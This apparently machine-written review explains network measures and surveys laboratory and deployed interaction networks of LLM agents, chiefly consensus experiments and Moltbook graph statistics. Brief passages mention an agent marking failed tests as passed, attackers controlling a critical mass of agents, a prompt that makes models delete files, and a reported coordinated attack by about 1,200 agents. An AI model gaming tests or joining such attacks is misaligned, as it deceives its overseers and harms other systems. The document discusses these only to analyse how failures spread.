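# Interaction networks of AI agents in the laboratory and in deployment

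## What is an interaction network, and what can its shape change?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as giving answers. It can send messages, run code, edit files and buy things. Where many agents work in one place, some can affect others. The agents (*nodes*) and the connections through which one can affect another (*links*) form an *interaction network*. The network's *topology* is the pattern of its links, regardless of what the nodes are.

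Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, point out that laboratory experiments on how language-model agents come to agree have mainly used *well-mixed* populations, the simplest topology, in which any agent can interact with any other. Deployed agents seldom interact this way. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, recorded 30 days of activity on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, and found that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of all engagement. In a network linking agents who reacted to the same post or comment at nearly the same time, the 1% of agents who most often lay on the shortest routes between others made up 46% of the intermediate stops on those routes. Whether a result from a well-mixed population holds in a network like Moltbook's depends on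 what the shape of a network can change.

### Ten agents as a ring, a star and a complete graph

Suppose a company uses ten agents to write and check software, and two agents are linked if they exchange messages. In a *ring*, each agent is linked to one neighbour on either side. In a *star*, an orchestrator, which hands out tasks and collects the results, is linked to each of the nine workers, which are not linked to each other. In a *complete graph*, every agent is linked to every other, as in the well-mixed population.

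An agent's *degree* is the number of links it has. Every agent has degree 2 in the ring and degree 9 in the complete graph. In the star, the orchestrator has degree 9 and each worker has degree 1, for an average of 1.8. A *hub* is a node whose degree is far above its network's average, so only the star has one. Agents in the complete graph have as many links as the orchestrator, but that is the average for their network. A network is *regular* if all its nodes have the same degree, as in the ring and the complete graph.

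*Clustering* measures how often two contacts of an agent also have a link to each other. For an agent $i$ with degree $k_i$ it is

$$C_i=\frac{\text{number of links among the contacts of } i}{k_i(k_i-1)/2}.$$

In the complete graph, an agent's nine contacts form 36 pairs, all of them linked, so $C_i=1$. The orchestrator in the star also has 36 pairs of contacts, but none are linked, so $C_i=0$. An agent on the ring has only one pair of contacts, and they are not linked, so $C_i=0$ there too. A worker in the star has one contact and therefore no pairs, which makes the fraction 0/0. Newman, in *The structure and function of complex networks*, sets it to 0 by convention. Averaging $C_i$ over the agents gives a clustering of 0 for the ring and the star, and 1 for the complete graph.

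Newman also gives an alternative formula, three times the number of triangles divided by the number of connected triples, which puts less weight on agents with few links. The two formulas can give quite different results. For the network of near-simultaneous reactions on Moltbook, Mukherjee and colleagues report 0.61 with the averaging formula and 0.39 with the alternative.

*Path length* is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents. The average over all pairs is 2.78 in the ring, 1.8 in the star and 1 in the complete graph.

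None of these drawings contains real groups, so *modularity* needs another one: two teams of five, every member linked to all its teammates, with a single link joining the teams. Modularity is, up to a constant factor, the number of links inside groups minus the number expected by chance, as *Modularity and community structure in networks* defines it. For a given division into groups,

$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{L}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2L}\right)^2\right],$$

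where $L$ is the number of links in the network, $L_c$ the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ the sum of its members' degrees. The two teams have 21 links, ten of them inside each team, so $Q=2(10/21-1/4)=0.45$.

| Ten agents as | Links | Degrees | Clustering | Mean path length | Modularity, split into halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | all 2 | 0 | 2.78 | 0.30 |
| Star | 9 | one 9, nine 1 | 0 | 1.80 | −0.15 |
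| Complete graph | 45 | all 9 | 1 | 1.00 | −0.06 |
| Two teams | 21 | eight 4, two 5 | 0.92 | 1.89 | 0.45 |

A network can have positive modularity without having meaningful groups. The ring scores 0.30 because cutting it into two arcs severs only two links. Researchers therefore compare a measured modularity with that of a *null model*, a randomised network that keeps chosen features such as every node's degree. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that Moltbook's modularity is well above the null model's. The complete graph in the table has 45 links and the ring has 10, so comparing them varies the amount of contact as well as its arrangement.

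Links can also have a direction. If the orchestrator only gives orders and never receives reports, it has nine outgoing links and no incoming ones, and nothing that starts in one worker can reach another. In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), a link runs from each agent to every agent it replied to. Agents average 11.7 incoming links and the same number of outgoing links, since every link leaves one agent and arrives at another. But the medians are 6 incoming and 1 outgoing, so at least half of the agents replied to no more than one other, while a few replied to a great many. Influence may well run in the opposite direction to these links, from author to replier, because an agent that replies to a post has presumably read it.

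### Standard network models

Drawings are no longer useful once a network has thousands of nodes, so researchers use a few models instead. The complete graph, which links every agent to every other, is the easiest to describe but needs the most links, about 50 million for 10,000 agents.

A *lattice* joins each node to its nearest neighbours in a regular arrangement such as a ring or a square grid. Routes between nodes are long. On a grid, the mean path length grows as the square root of the number of nodes, according to *Complex networks analysis in socioeconomic models* (2014). On a simple ring, it grows in proportion to the number of nodes, so two agents on a ring of 10,000 are on average 2,500 steps apart.

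In a *random graph*, every possible link is present with the same probability. Routes are short, triangles are rare, and degrees stay close to the average. With 10,000 agents and an average degree of 4, only about one such graph in ten thousand would have an agent with 20 contacts. In a variant, the random regular network, every node has exactly the same degree and only the choice of partners is random.

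The *small-world network* of Watts and Strogatz (1998) starts from a lattice with many triangles and redirects a few of its links to random nodes. These shortcuts reduce the mean path length, so that it grows only as the logarithm of the number of nodes, while most of the triangles remain. *Characterizing the structural diversity of complex networks across domains* (2017) notes that small-world structure and unequal degrees (the presence of hubs) are separate properties, and a network can have either without the other.

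A network with hubs has a *heavy-tailed degree distribution*, in which most nodes have few links and a few have very many. In *Emergence of scaling in random networks* (1999), Barabási and Albert grew such a network by linking each new node to existing nodes with probability proportional to their degree. A node with 40 links is ten times as likely to gain the next one as a node with 4, so nodes that gain links early tend to gain more. Another method is to draw each node's degree from a heavy-tailed distribution, then link nodes at random to match those degrees. Passaro and colleagues built their most unequal network this way, with 10,000 agents, degrees between 4 and 100, and an average degree of 8.64.

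### The dispute over power laws

Barabási and Albert's growth rule produces a particular heavy tail, a *power law*, in which the share of nodes with degree $k$ is proportional to $k^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=2.5$, nodes with 20 links are 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 10, and nodes with 200 are 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 100. Such networks are called *scale-free* because this ratio is the same at every scale, and for years researchers reported them nearly everywhere.

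Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, statistically tested the claim on 928 data sets from biology, technology, transport, information systems and social life. Only 4% met their strictest definition of scale-free, and 49% met none of their definitions. The log-normal, a skewed distribution that is not scale-free, fitted at least as well as the power law in 88% of cases.

Defenders of the scale-free claim replied that the test used the wrong criterion. In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done* (2018), a response to an earlier preprint of the paper, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues argue that no real data come from a pure power law, and that scale-free networks are not rare if the test allows deviations that leave the tail's exponent unchanged. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) attributes many apparent departures from a power law to the limited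 size of the samples.

Part of the trouble comes from fitting the power law. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, refitted 3,440 degree sequences from Broido and Clauset's collection by two methods, which gave exponents on opposite sides of 3 for 10.6% of the sequences. In theory, when the exponent is below 3, the variance of the degrees grows without limit as the network grows, and in some models of contagion the threshold for an outbreak then falls to zero.

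The outcome of this dispute matters little for populations of agents. *Rare and everywhere* (Holme, 2019) reports that most network scientists already thought it mattered far more whether a distribution is heavy-tailed than whether a power law fits it. Holme adds that the vanishing threshold is strictly a property of infinite networks, and every platform is finite. On Moltbook, for example, Mukherjee and colleagues fitted exponents between 1.95 and 2.83, but the goodness-of-fit values were between 0.00 and 0.02, well below the 0.1 that Broido and Clauset require to count a power law as plausible. The degrees are still very unequal, and an agent with a thousand contacts is a hub whichever formula describes the tail.

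### What counts as a link

So far a link has meant an exchange of messages. It could equally mean that one agent reads another's post, calls another as a tool, or pays another, or that two agents write to the same file or memory. The same population has a different network depending on what counts as a link.

The definition of a link can greatly change the network. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, built two networks from twelve days of activity on Moltbook. When they linked any two agents that had posted in the same community, 10,191 agents had about 32 million links, some 60% of all possible pairs. When they linked agents only if one had commented on the other's post, 14,067 agents had 108,512 links, about 0.1% of possible pairs. The first network makes the forum look close to a well-mixed population, but two agents can post in the same community of thousands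 without either reading the other's posts.

A shared memory raises a related problem. Suppose ten agents read and write one common file. If the file counts as a node, the network is a star with the file at its centre. If only agents count as nodes, and a link means that two agents share the file, the network is a complete graph. The agents are the same in both drawings, but a careless reader could conclude from the first that the system has a hub and from the second that it doesn't.

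The right definition of an interaction network depends on what might travel through it. A false claim can spread through any post that another agent reads, so the relevant network records which agents read whose posts, and platforms rarely publish that information. The Moltbook data of Mukherjee and colleagues have six types of relation (an agent posted, commented or upvoted; a comment replied to another; a post belonged to a community; a post appeared in a feed), and only the last bears on what agents could have seen. Passaro and colleagues recount that in July 2026 about 1,200 agents at OpenAI coordinated an attack on another company's systems through more than 70,000 messages and files. A network built only from the messages would have left out the coordination that went through files.

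### Links and shared parts

Agents can fail together without any link between them. Suppose the ten agents are disconnected but all use the same language model. If some wording of a request makes that model delete files it should keep, each agent that receives the wording may delete its files. This is a *common-cause failure*, and it comes from something the agents share, such as a model, a software library, or a cloud provider.

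Two agents are linked if what one does can change what the other receives. A reference database that agents can only read is a shared part. If they can also write to it, it is a link as well, because one agent can leave an instruction there for another to read. Cutting links may contain a problem that spreads from agent to agent, but it does not help when ten agents have the same flaw. Fixing that requires repairing the model or using a mixture of models. A spreading problem and a shared flaw are easy to confuse from outside, because in both cases many agents misbehave at about the same time.

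### What the shape might change

Suppose one of the ten agents starts marking failed tests as passed. The network might determine whether the habit spreads at all. If an agent adopts the habit only after seeing three contacts do it, it cannot spread on the ring, where no agent has more than two contacts.

Speed is simpler to work out, at least for a message that every agent immediately forwards to all its contacts. The message reaches everyone in five steps on the ring, at most two in the star and one in the complete graph. How far it spreads depends on which agents decline to forward it. If the orchestrator in the star declines, a message that starts with a worker reaches only the orchestrator. On the ring, two agents must decline to cut off the stretch between them. In the complete graph, declining protects no one, since every agent hears from the source directly.

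When agents have to settle on one of two options, such as two names for the same thing, the network might also affect which one they choose. Passaro and colleagues study this with the *naming game*, in which pairs of agents meet repeatedly and score when they produce the same word.

A network's shape could also change how many agents an attacker needs to control. Passaro and colleagues measure this as a *critical mass*, the smallest fraction of agents, all promoting one option and never changing, that overturns an established convention in at least half of the runs. In a star of ten agents, the critical mass could depend heavily on which agents the attacker controls, since the orchestrator has direct contact with nine others and a worker with only one. On a ring or in a complete graph, any single agent is as good a target as any other. An experiment on a well-mixed population therefore cannot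 measure what an attacker gains by targeting the hubs.

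## Who interacts with whom in laboratory experiments on AI agents?

In most laboratory experiments, no agent has a distinct position in the network. The experimenter either pairs agents at random or lets every agent see what all the others are doing. These well-mixed populations are usual in experiments on agreement. Baumann and Starnini (2026) point out in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* that such populations also predominate in studies that predict a population's behaviour from a single agent's responses. Fewer experiments put agents on small fixed graphs, in teams with a designed structure, or in simulated towns and social media platforms.

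### Random pairing

With random pairing, as in the usual naming game, the experimenter repeatedly draws two agents at random and lets them interact, so no agent has a better position than another or any lasting neighbours. In a population of 100, an agent has only a 1 in 99 chance of meeting the same partner in its next interaction. Two agents therefore cannot sustain an option between themselves after everyone else has abandoned it.

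Keeping the same neighbours matters even when the agents are very simple. *Dynamics of Majority Rule in Two-State Interacting Spins Systems* describes agents that repeatedly form small groups, in which everyone adopts the majority opinion. The time for $N$ agents to reach consensus grows as $\ln N$ if group members come from anywhere in the population, but if they are adjacent on a lattice, it grows as a power of $N$ and varies greatly from run to run. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 doubles $\ln N$ but multiplies $N$ by 100. According to *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007), when groups are random and the population is large, the opinion that more than half of the agents hold at the start wins.

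### Groups in which every agent sees all the others

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) tested whether groups of agents can settle on one of two meaningless options, called k and z. Each group started evenly split. At every step, one randomly chosen agent received a list of all the other agents and the option each supported, and replied with its own choice. Agents had no memory of earlier steps. The experimenters randomly swapped the two labels between steps to cancel out any bias a model had toward one letter. A later version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*, but the ten models in the preprint date from 2023 and 2024, so the numbers below describe results from older models.

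In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity in all 20 runs, and Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo in none. To explain the difference, De Marzo and colleagues measured how likely an agent was to choose the first option, given the lead $m$ of that option (its supporters minus its opponents, divided by $N$). For every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, the probability was close to

$$P(m)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m)+1\right].$$

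The *majority force* $\beta$ measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. When the group is split 60 to 40 ($m=0.2$), an agent with $\beta=0.5$ sides with the majority 55% of the time, and one with $\beta=3$ does so 77% of the time.

If opinions count as +1 and −1, the chosen agent's new opinion is on average $2P(m)-1=\tanh(\beta m)$, so $m$ drifts towards $\tanh(\beta m)$. Near an even split, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is about $\beta m$, so a small lead grows if $\beta>1$ and shrinks if $\beta<1$. A growing lead levels off where $m=\tanh(\beta m)$. At $\beta=1.5$, this means 93% of the agents are on one side.

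Unanimity requires a larger $\beta$, because no dissenters can remain. For large $\beta$, the expected number of dissenters is about $Ne^{-2\beta}$, which falls below one when $\beta$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, or about 2 for a group of 50 and 3.5 for a group of 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of the random fluctuations.

The threshold therefore rises with group size, while $\beta$ fell for most of the models as groups grew. $\beta$ crossed the threshold at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Beyond this *critical group size*, unanimity takes impractically long. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. For the critical size of human groups, De Marzo and colleagues use Dunbar's number, an estimate that one person can maintain about 200 relationships.

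In a complete graph, each agent has one fewer contact than there are agents, so the experiment cannot show which number weakens the majority force as it grows. These figures are therefore not necessarily limits on the size of a population. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026), a reanalysis, attributes the weakening to the agents' perception. Its agents always followed a 75–25 majority, whatever the group size, and only weak majorities became harder to read as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues, however, had found that longer lists made little difference to the models' performance in simple counting tasks, and they connect the decline to the social setting and the prompt. If the length of the list matters rather than the size of the population, an agent that follows 20 accounts on a platform of a million is in much the same position as an agent in a group of 21, and the critical group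 size does not limit the size of a platform.

### Small fixed graphs

On a fixed graph, agents keep the same neighbours throughout. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) placed 100 agents on ten fixed graphs. Mason and Watts designed the original versions for experiments with people, and Barkoczi and Galesic enlarged them. One is a complete graph and one is a lattice. In the other eight, every agent has 19 links, and the links are arranged to make some property of the graph as large or as small as possible. Clustering, for instance, ranges from 0.01 to 0.98 across these eight graphs. Some of them have brokers, which are agents through which many of the shortest routes pass, but none has a hub.

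Mehdizadeh and Hilbert first measured how a single agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, reacts to disagreement. The prompt gave the agent a yes-or-no question, its previous answer, and the percentage of its ten peers who had answered the opposite. The question they later used in the network experiments was whether the agent felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. Agents that had said yes switched in half of the trials once 55% of their peers disagreed, while agents that had said no switched that often only once 95% disagreed.

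On each network, 80 agents started with one answer and 20 with the other, in random positions. Agents reconsidered one at a time for up to 25 rounds, and each condition had ten runs. When the majority answer was no, all ten networks reached consensus in every run, usually in four or five rounds. When it was yes, the outcome depended heavily on the network. The lattice reached consensus in every run, in 4.8 rounds on average, while the complete graph and the network with the highest clustering never did. Two networks with strong brokers reached consensus in 40% and 50% of runs, a difference too small to be meaningful with ten runs each.

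Mehdizadeh and Hilbert had expected decentralised networks with short routes to do best, but concluded that dense connections or brokers can help a minority hold out. The single-agent thresholds suggest a simpler explanation, at least for the complete graph. When 20 of the 100 agents say no, each of them sees 80 of its 99 contacts disagree, or 81%, but needs 95% to switch. Each agent saying yes sees 20% disagree and needs 55%, so hardly any agents have reason to switch. If the majority says no instead, the agents saying yes see 81% disagree, well above their 55% threshold, and they switch.

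On the lattice, neighbourhoods differ by chance, so a few agents who say no have almost no neighbours who also say no. These agents switch, which leaves their neighbours with less support for saying no. The most clustered network is close to a set of separate complete graphs of 20 agents each, and it would stall for the same reason as the large complete graph. This explanation fits only roughly, because the thresholds come from prompts with ten peers.

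In these graphs, agents can keep the same neighbours and occupy different positions, but none can be a hub because every agent has the same number of neighbours. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert placed the minority at random, so their experiment also cannot show what a minority would gain by occupying the brokers' positions.

Information can travel outside the links of a fixed graph. In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), agents on several kinds of network try to agree on red or blue. Depending on the condition, they can send no messages, message only their neighbours, or message everyone. Most of the open models failed to agree unless they could message everyone. For most of them, the largest agreeing group was even smaller with messages between neighbours than with no messages. When every agent can message every other, the interaction network is a complete graph,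 regardless of which network the experimenter assigned.

### Teams with a designed structure

Groups of agents that work together on a task usually have a structure that suits it. In a chain, a planner passes its plan to a programmer, who passes code to a tester. A tree extends the star, in that the orchestrator's subordinates have subordinates of their own. Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentSociety* that frameworks such as CAMEL and AgentScope use message passing to fix the order in which agents act, and that this works well for programming.

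One reason for such structures is to limit communication. *Building MCP-native hierarchical AI scientist ecosystems* (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools and data) warns that possible interactions in a flat team grow with the square of the number of agents, and that useful updates get lost among irrelevant ones. A flat team of 100 agents has 4,950 possible pairs, while a star or tree of the same size has only 99 links.

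In a star network, the orchestrator has a higher degree than the workers, and an experimenter can choose which to corrupt. But the orchestrator also has different instructions and often more authority, so if corrupting it does more damage, its degree may not be the reason. To separate the effects of degree and role, an experimenter would need to give the same job to agents with different numbers of links.

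### Simulated towns and platforms

Among laboratory experiments, simulations of social life have the networks most like those of deployed agents. The best known is Generative Agents, by Park and colleagues (2023), which *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes as a simulated town of 25 agents. The network depends on which agents run into each other and isn't set in advance. Agents can differ in how many contacts they have, but none can have more than 24, so the degree distribution can't have a heavy tail.

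Other simulations have hubs by design. In *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (2024), voters discuss an election on a simulated social media server. Every agent follows every candidate, and the remaining links are random. Making the candidates hubs is reasonable for an election, but it means the result cannot show whether hubs would have formed on their own.

OASIS, a simulator of X and Reddit, can run a million agents. In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used it with two quite different kinds of network. For one, they retrieved the actual follow relationships of Twitter users to replay 198 real cascades, each involving 100 to 700 users. The simulated cascades were about as large and broad as the real ones, with an average error of around 30%, but did not spread as many steps from the original post.

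For the million-agent run, Yang and colleagues generated the links by a rule. They took 196 real users with many followers as core users and had a language model invent the rest. Each invented user drew two topics of interest and had a 0.1 probability of following each core user who shared one (the main text gives 0.2). Yang and colleagues say this preserves the scale-free nature of social networks, but they do not compare the resulting degrees with those of a real platform.

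A rough calculation suggests that the match would be poor. If all nine topics were equally popular, each core user would begin with some 20,000 followers and each of the million others with none. Unequal popularity would vary the core users' follower counts somewhat, but the network would still be a set of overlapping stars, without the many accounts with a moderate number of followers that a heavy-tailed distribution has. New follows during the run could create such accounts, but the run lasted only 60 steps. An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of being active in each step, so about 55% of them would never have acted.

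The follow network in OASIS is also only part of the interaction network, because a recommender shows agents posts from accounts they do not follow. When Yang and colleagues switched the recommender off, most cascades ended early.

AgentSociety, the simulator of Piao and colleagues, has run more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city. The user supplies the social network, which can change during the simulation as relationships change, so how realistic the links are depends on what the user loads. Piao and colleagues report that their results agree with those of real-world experiments, but a simulation can match real outcomes even when its network is wrong.

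*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025) has the largest population so far. It simulates opinions spreading among a billion agents on a network grown by Barabási and Albert's rule. The researchers chose this rule on the grounds that many real networks are approximately scale-free, a claim that Broido and Clauset dispute. Few of the agents are run directly by a language model. A small neural network, trained to imitate a language model's reactions, makes most of the decisions. In a test with 10,000 agents, opinions changed in much the same way whether the neural network made all of the decisions or none.

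Guan and colleagues also made a direct comparison with a real network. They ran the same 1,000 agents on six networks, one of them a piece of the friendship network of the streaming platform Twitch. On three sparse networks, opinions stayed as spread out as at the start. On the Twitch network and two artificial ones of similar density, they moved closer together and drifted towards scepticism. The average stance, on a scale from −1 to 1, ended at −0.269 on the Twitch network and −0.270 on a random graph with as many links, although clustering was 0.31 in the former and 0.05 in the latter. In this experiment the number of links mattered much more than their arrangement. (Guan and colleagues also say that matching the density closes only 57% of the gap between the sparse networks and Twitch, which is hard to square with those two averages.)

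The table lists the main designs. The studies from 2023 and 2024 are now historical, since their models are long out of date, but later experiments still use the same interaction structures.

| Study | Year | Agents | Structure | What each agent sees | Do degrees vary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative Agents | 2023 | 25 | Simulated town | Agents and events nearby | Yes, up to 24 |
| De Marzo and colleagues | 2024 | 10 to 1,000 | Complete graph | Every other agent's opinion | No |
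| Yang and colleagues, replayed cascades | 2024 | 100 to 700 per cascade | Real follow lists | Followed and recommended posts | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, largest run | 2024 | 1 million | Follow network generated by a rule | Followed and recommended posts | Yes, with 196 hubs |
| *A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* | 2024 | 20 in one version | All follow the candidates; other links random | Posts on a simulated server | Yes |
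| Piao and colleagues | 2025 | Over 10,000 | Network supplied by the user | Messages from contacts and nearby agents | Depends on the network |
| Guan and colleagues, largest run | 2025 | 1 billion | Barabási–Albert network | Opinions of well-connected contacts | Yes |
| Guan and colleagues, comparison | 2025 | 1,000 | Six networks, one from Twitch | What its contacts say | Yes |
| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | 2025 | 100 | Ten fixed graphs | Percentage of contacts who disagree | No |
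| Baumann and Starnini | 2026 | 1,000 | Random and Barabási–Albert graphs | Number of contacts, and how many shared a post | Yes |
| Passaro and colleagues | 2026 | 10,000 | Heavy-tailed random graph, among others | One partner at a time | Yes, from 4 to 100 |

### Why simple structures dominate

The most obvious reason is the money and computing power that large simulations require. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes them as a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and how accurately each one behaves. De Marzo and colleagues left Claude 3 Opus out of their analysis of group size because it was too expensive, and measured only once how long a group of 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to reach consensus. The million-agent run of OASIS used 24 high-end graphics processors for up to a week.

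Experiments cost less when they use small populations and few networks. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert tested ten networks under two starting conditions, with ten runs of each combination. That made 200 runs of up to 2,500 queries each, or as many as 500,000 queries, while a single network would have needed a tenth of that. The complete graph is not in itself a cheaper choice, because each agent's prompt has to list every other agent's opinion. In a group of 1,000, that means 999 opinions per prompt, whereas the prompt for an agent with 19 contacts lists only 19.

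Experimenters also want results they can compare with those for people. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert reused networks from human experiments, and Yang and colleagues repeated a 2013 experiment in which comments started with one like or one dislike. Their agents tended to add more dislikes after an initial dislike, while people tended to correct it. Such comparisons are fair only if the agents face the same set-up as the people did, including its simplifications.

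Complete graphs also simplify the mathematics. *Mean-field theory* replaces an agent's contacts by the population average. In a large complete graph this is almost exact, because an agent's contacts are everyone but itself. One equation for $m$ then describes the group, however many agents it has. De Marzo and colleagues could borrow their theory from physics, because their formula for $P(m)$ also describes a simple model of a magnet in which every atom acts on every other. On a lattice, the average is not enough, and one has to track which agents are neighbors.

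Simple designs are convenient, but a better reason to use them is that they isolate one cause. De Marzo and colleagues gave all ten models the same structure and the same task, so the differences in unanimity must come from the models. If each model had run on its own platform with its own recommender, those differences could also have explained why GPT-4 Turbo reached unanimity and GPT-3.5 Turbo did not. A failure that appears in a complete graph also evidently does not need hubs or closed groups to start.

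Baumann and Starnini add that an agent given the same prompt behaves the same way in a measurement as in a population, which one cannot assume of people. An experimenter can therefore measure one agent's responses and predict how a network of such agents will behave, much as the 55% and 95% thresholds explain the stalemate in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's complete graph. This works only if the measurement covers the situations that agents encounter on the network. A response measured with 50 contacts may not hold for an agent with 5 or 5,000, and the decline of $\beta$ in larger groups suggests that it does not.

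## Who interacts with whom when AI agents are deployed?

In an experiment, researchers set the network before the agents start. Among deployed agents, links come from a platform's feed, a list of paid services or an orchestrator's instructions, and researchers have to reconstruct them from whatever records exist. Two systems, the agent forum Moltbook and the payment system x402, leave detailed public records. Teams run by an orchestrator mostly work inside companies, where outsiders may know the design but cannot see the agents' interactions.

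### The hubs of Moltbook

Moltbook works like Reddit: agents post in topic communities, vote and comment on each other's posts, and reply to comments. The agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes each of them every four hours or more to browse the forum and decide whether to write something. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, looked at how 67,836 pairs of agents first came into contact. In 85.9% of cases, one agent had commented on a new post by the other that had fewer than ten upvotes. Only 0.8% of first contacts came from one agent mentioning the other by name. Most links therefore depend on which posts are in the feed when an agent wakes up.

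The top tenth of agents on Moltbook received nearly half of all incoming interactions, according to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*. The paper covers the forum up to 2 February 2026 and links each commenter to the agent it was answering, which gives a network of 17,417 agents and 161,320 directed links.

Upvotes are far more concentrated than posts. Price and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has everything. Across the 15,083 accounts in their data, it was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. Without those accounts, the coefficient for upvotes was still 0.786.

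Upvotes are a poor guide to the interaction network because Moltbook publishes only totals, not who voted. The most popular post had 886,840 upvotes, but *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) counted only 184,909 agents that wrote anything in the forum's first eight months. Most of the upvotes on that post must have come from accounts that never wrote anything or that voted repeatedly.

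Comments show who responded to whom, and they reveal two kinds of hub: agents that receive comments from many others, and agents that comment on many posts. Price and colleagues ranked agents by both measures, and the two top-twenty lists had no account in common. Senator_Tommy, one of the most popular authors, received comments from 288 agents but commented on posts by only 12.

The agents with the most links are commenters. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), Li, Ma and colleagues found one account with 16,879 links in a network of 22,021 agents, while the agent they rank as most influential had incoming links from 1,244. In *A Comparative Analysis of Social Network Topology in Reddit and Moltbook* (2026), Zhu, Tyson and Hui measured how closely each network's outgoing links resemble a star, where a perfect star scores 1. Moltbook scored 0.44 and Reddit 0.003, but incoming links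 were less concentrated on Moltbook than on Reddit.

The difference matters for contagion. An account that comments on thousands of posts has presumably read all of them, so it is very exposed to anything spreading on the platform. Its ability to pass anything on depends on how many agents read its comments, which nobody outside the platform can see.

### One forum, three networks

Linking all agents that posted in the same community makes Moltbook look almost well-mixed, as the first of Price and colleagues' two networks showed. The cause is one community, m/general, which had 67.8% of all posts in the first three and a half days, according to *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*. When every pair of posters is linked, a community with 8,000 posters has 32 million links by itself, about as many as the whole network has.

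Price and colleagues then removed every community with more than 100 members. This left 804 agents, only 8% of the total, in 99 groups, with 3,368 links and a modularity of 0.90. These groups are largely separate, but the way links are defined makes a high modularity almost inevitable, because any two agents who post in the same small community are linked and 88% of agents post in only one community.

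The comment network lies between these extremes. A group-finding algorithm divided it into 56 groups, with a modularity of 0.30, and about 70% of links ran between groups. The modularity score comes from a variant of the formula that favours smaller groups, but *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* also reports 0.30. This is the most useful of the three networks for studying how a false claim might spread, because an agent that comments on a post has normally received its text. However, it omits agents that read the post without commenting.

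### Disagreements about reciprocity and clustering

*Reciprocity* is the share of directed links that have a matching link in the opposite direction. Published values for Moltbook range from 1% to 20%, and clustering values vary even more.

| Study | Period (2026) | A link means | Agents | Directed links | Reciprocity | Clustering, triangle formula | Clustering, averaged over agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
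| *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* | 27–31 January | Comment on a post, or reply to a comment | 5,981 | 70,145 | 19.7% | 0.043 | 0.470 |
| Li, Ma and colleagues | To 4 February | The same | 22,021 | 209,504 | 12.9% | – | 0.542 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 27 January–10 February | The same | 39,557 | 697,688 | 13.6% | 0.008 | 0.330 |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | Comment on a post only | 14,067 | 109,032 | 1.0% | 0.026 | – |
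| Li | To early February | Comment on a post only | 22,620 | 68,207 | 1.1% | – | – |

The two low values for reciprocity come from the two studies that ignore replies to comments. If agent A comments on B's post and B replies to that comment, the first three studies count a link in each direction. The other two count only A's comment, and record a link from B to A only if B comments on one of A's posts. Often A has no posts to comment on, since 32% of the accounts in Price and colleagues' data had never written one.

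Replies are rare on Moltbook, but there are enough of them to explain the gap. Zhu and colleagues' network has a reciprocity of 13.6%, or about 47,000 mutual pairs, and their data contain 139,981 replies, so about one reply in three would have to complete a mutual pair. In Li, Ma and colleagues' data, about two in three would have to. That is a large share, but an agent's most common reason to reply is probably that another agent has just commented on its post.

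Coverage may also contribute to the difference in reciprocity. Price and colleagues collected 20,040 posts, whereas Zhu and colleagues found 420,259 over nearly the same period, and a missing post can make a mutual link look one-way. But Li had 91,792 posts and found almost the same reciprocity as Price and colleagues, so the definition is probably the main reason for the difference.

Li compares the 1.1% reciprocity with 20 to 30% in human social networks and concludes that agents reciprocate 23 times less. This exaggerates the difference if the human figures include ordinary replies. Zhu and colleagues applied the same definition of reciprocity to Moltbook and to a week of Reddit activity, and found 13.6% on Moltbook and 31.0% on Reddit, which is 2.3 times as high.

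The clustering figures disagree mostly because they come from two different formulas. For example, two prolific commenters might be linked to each other and to the same 1,000 ordinary agents, which have no other links. Each ordinary agent's two contacts are linked to each other, so its clustering is 1, and the average over all agents is 0.998. But each commenter has 1,001 contacts, which form about half a million pairs, and hardly any of those pairs are linked. The triangle formula includes all these pairs, so it gives 0.003.

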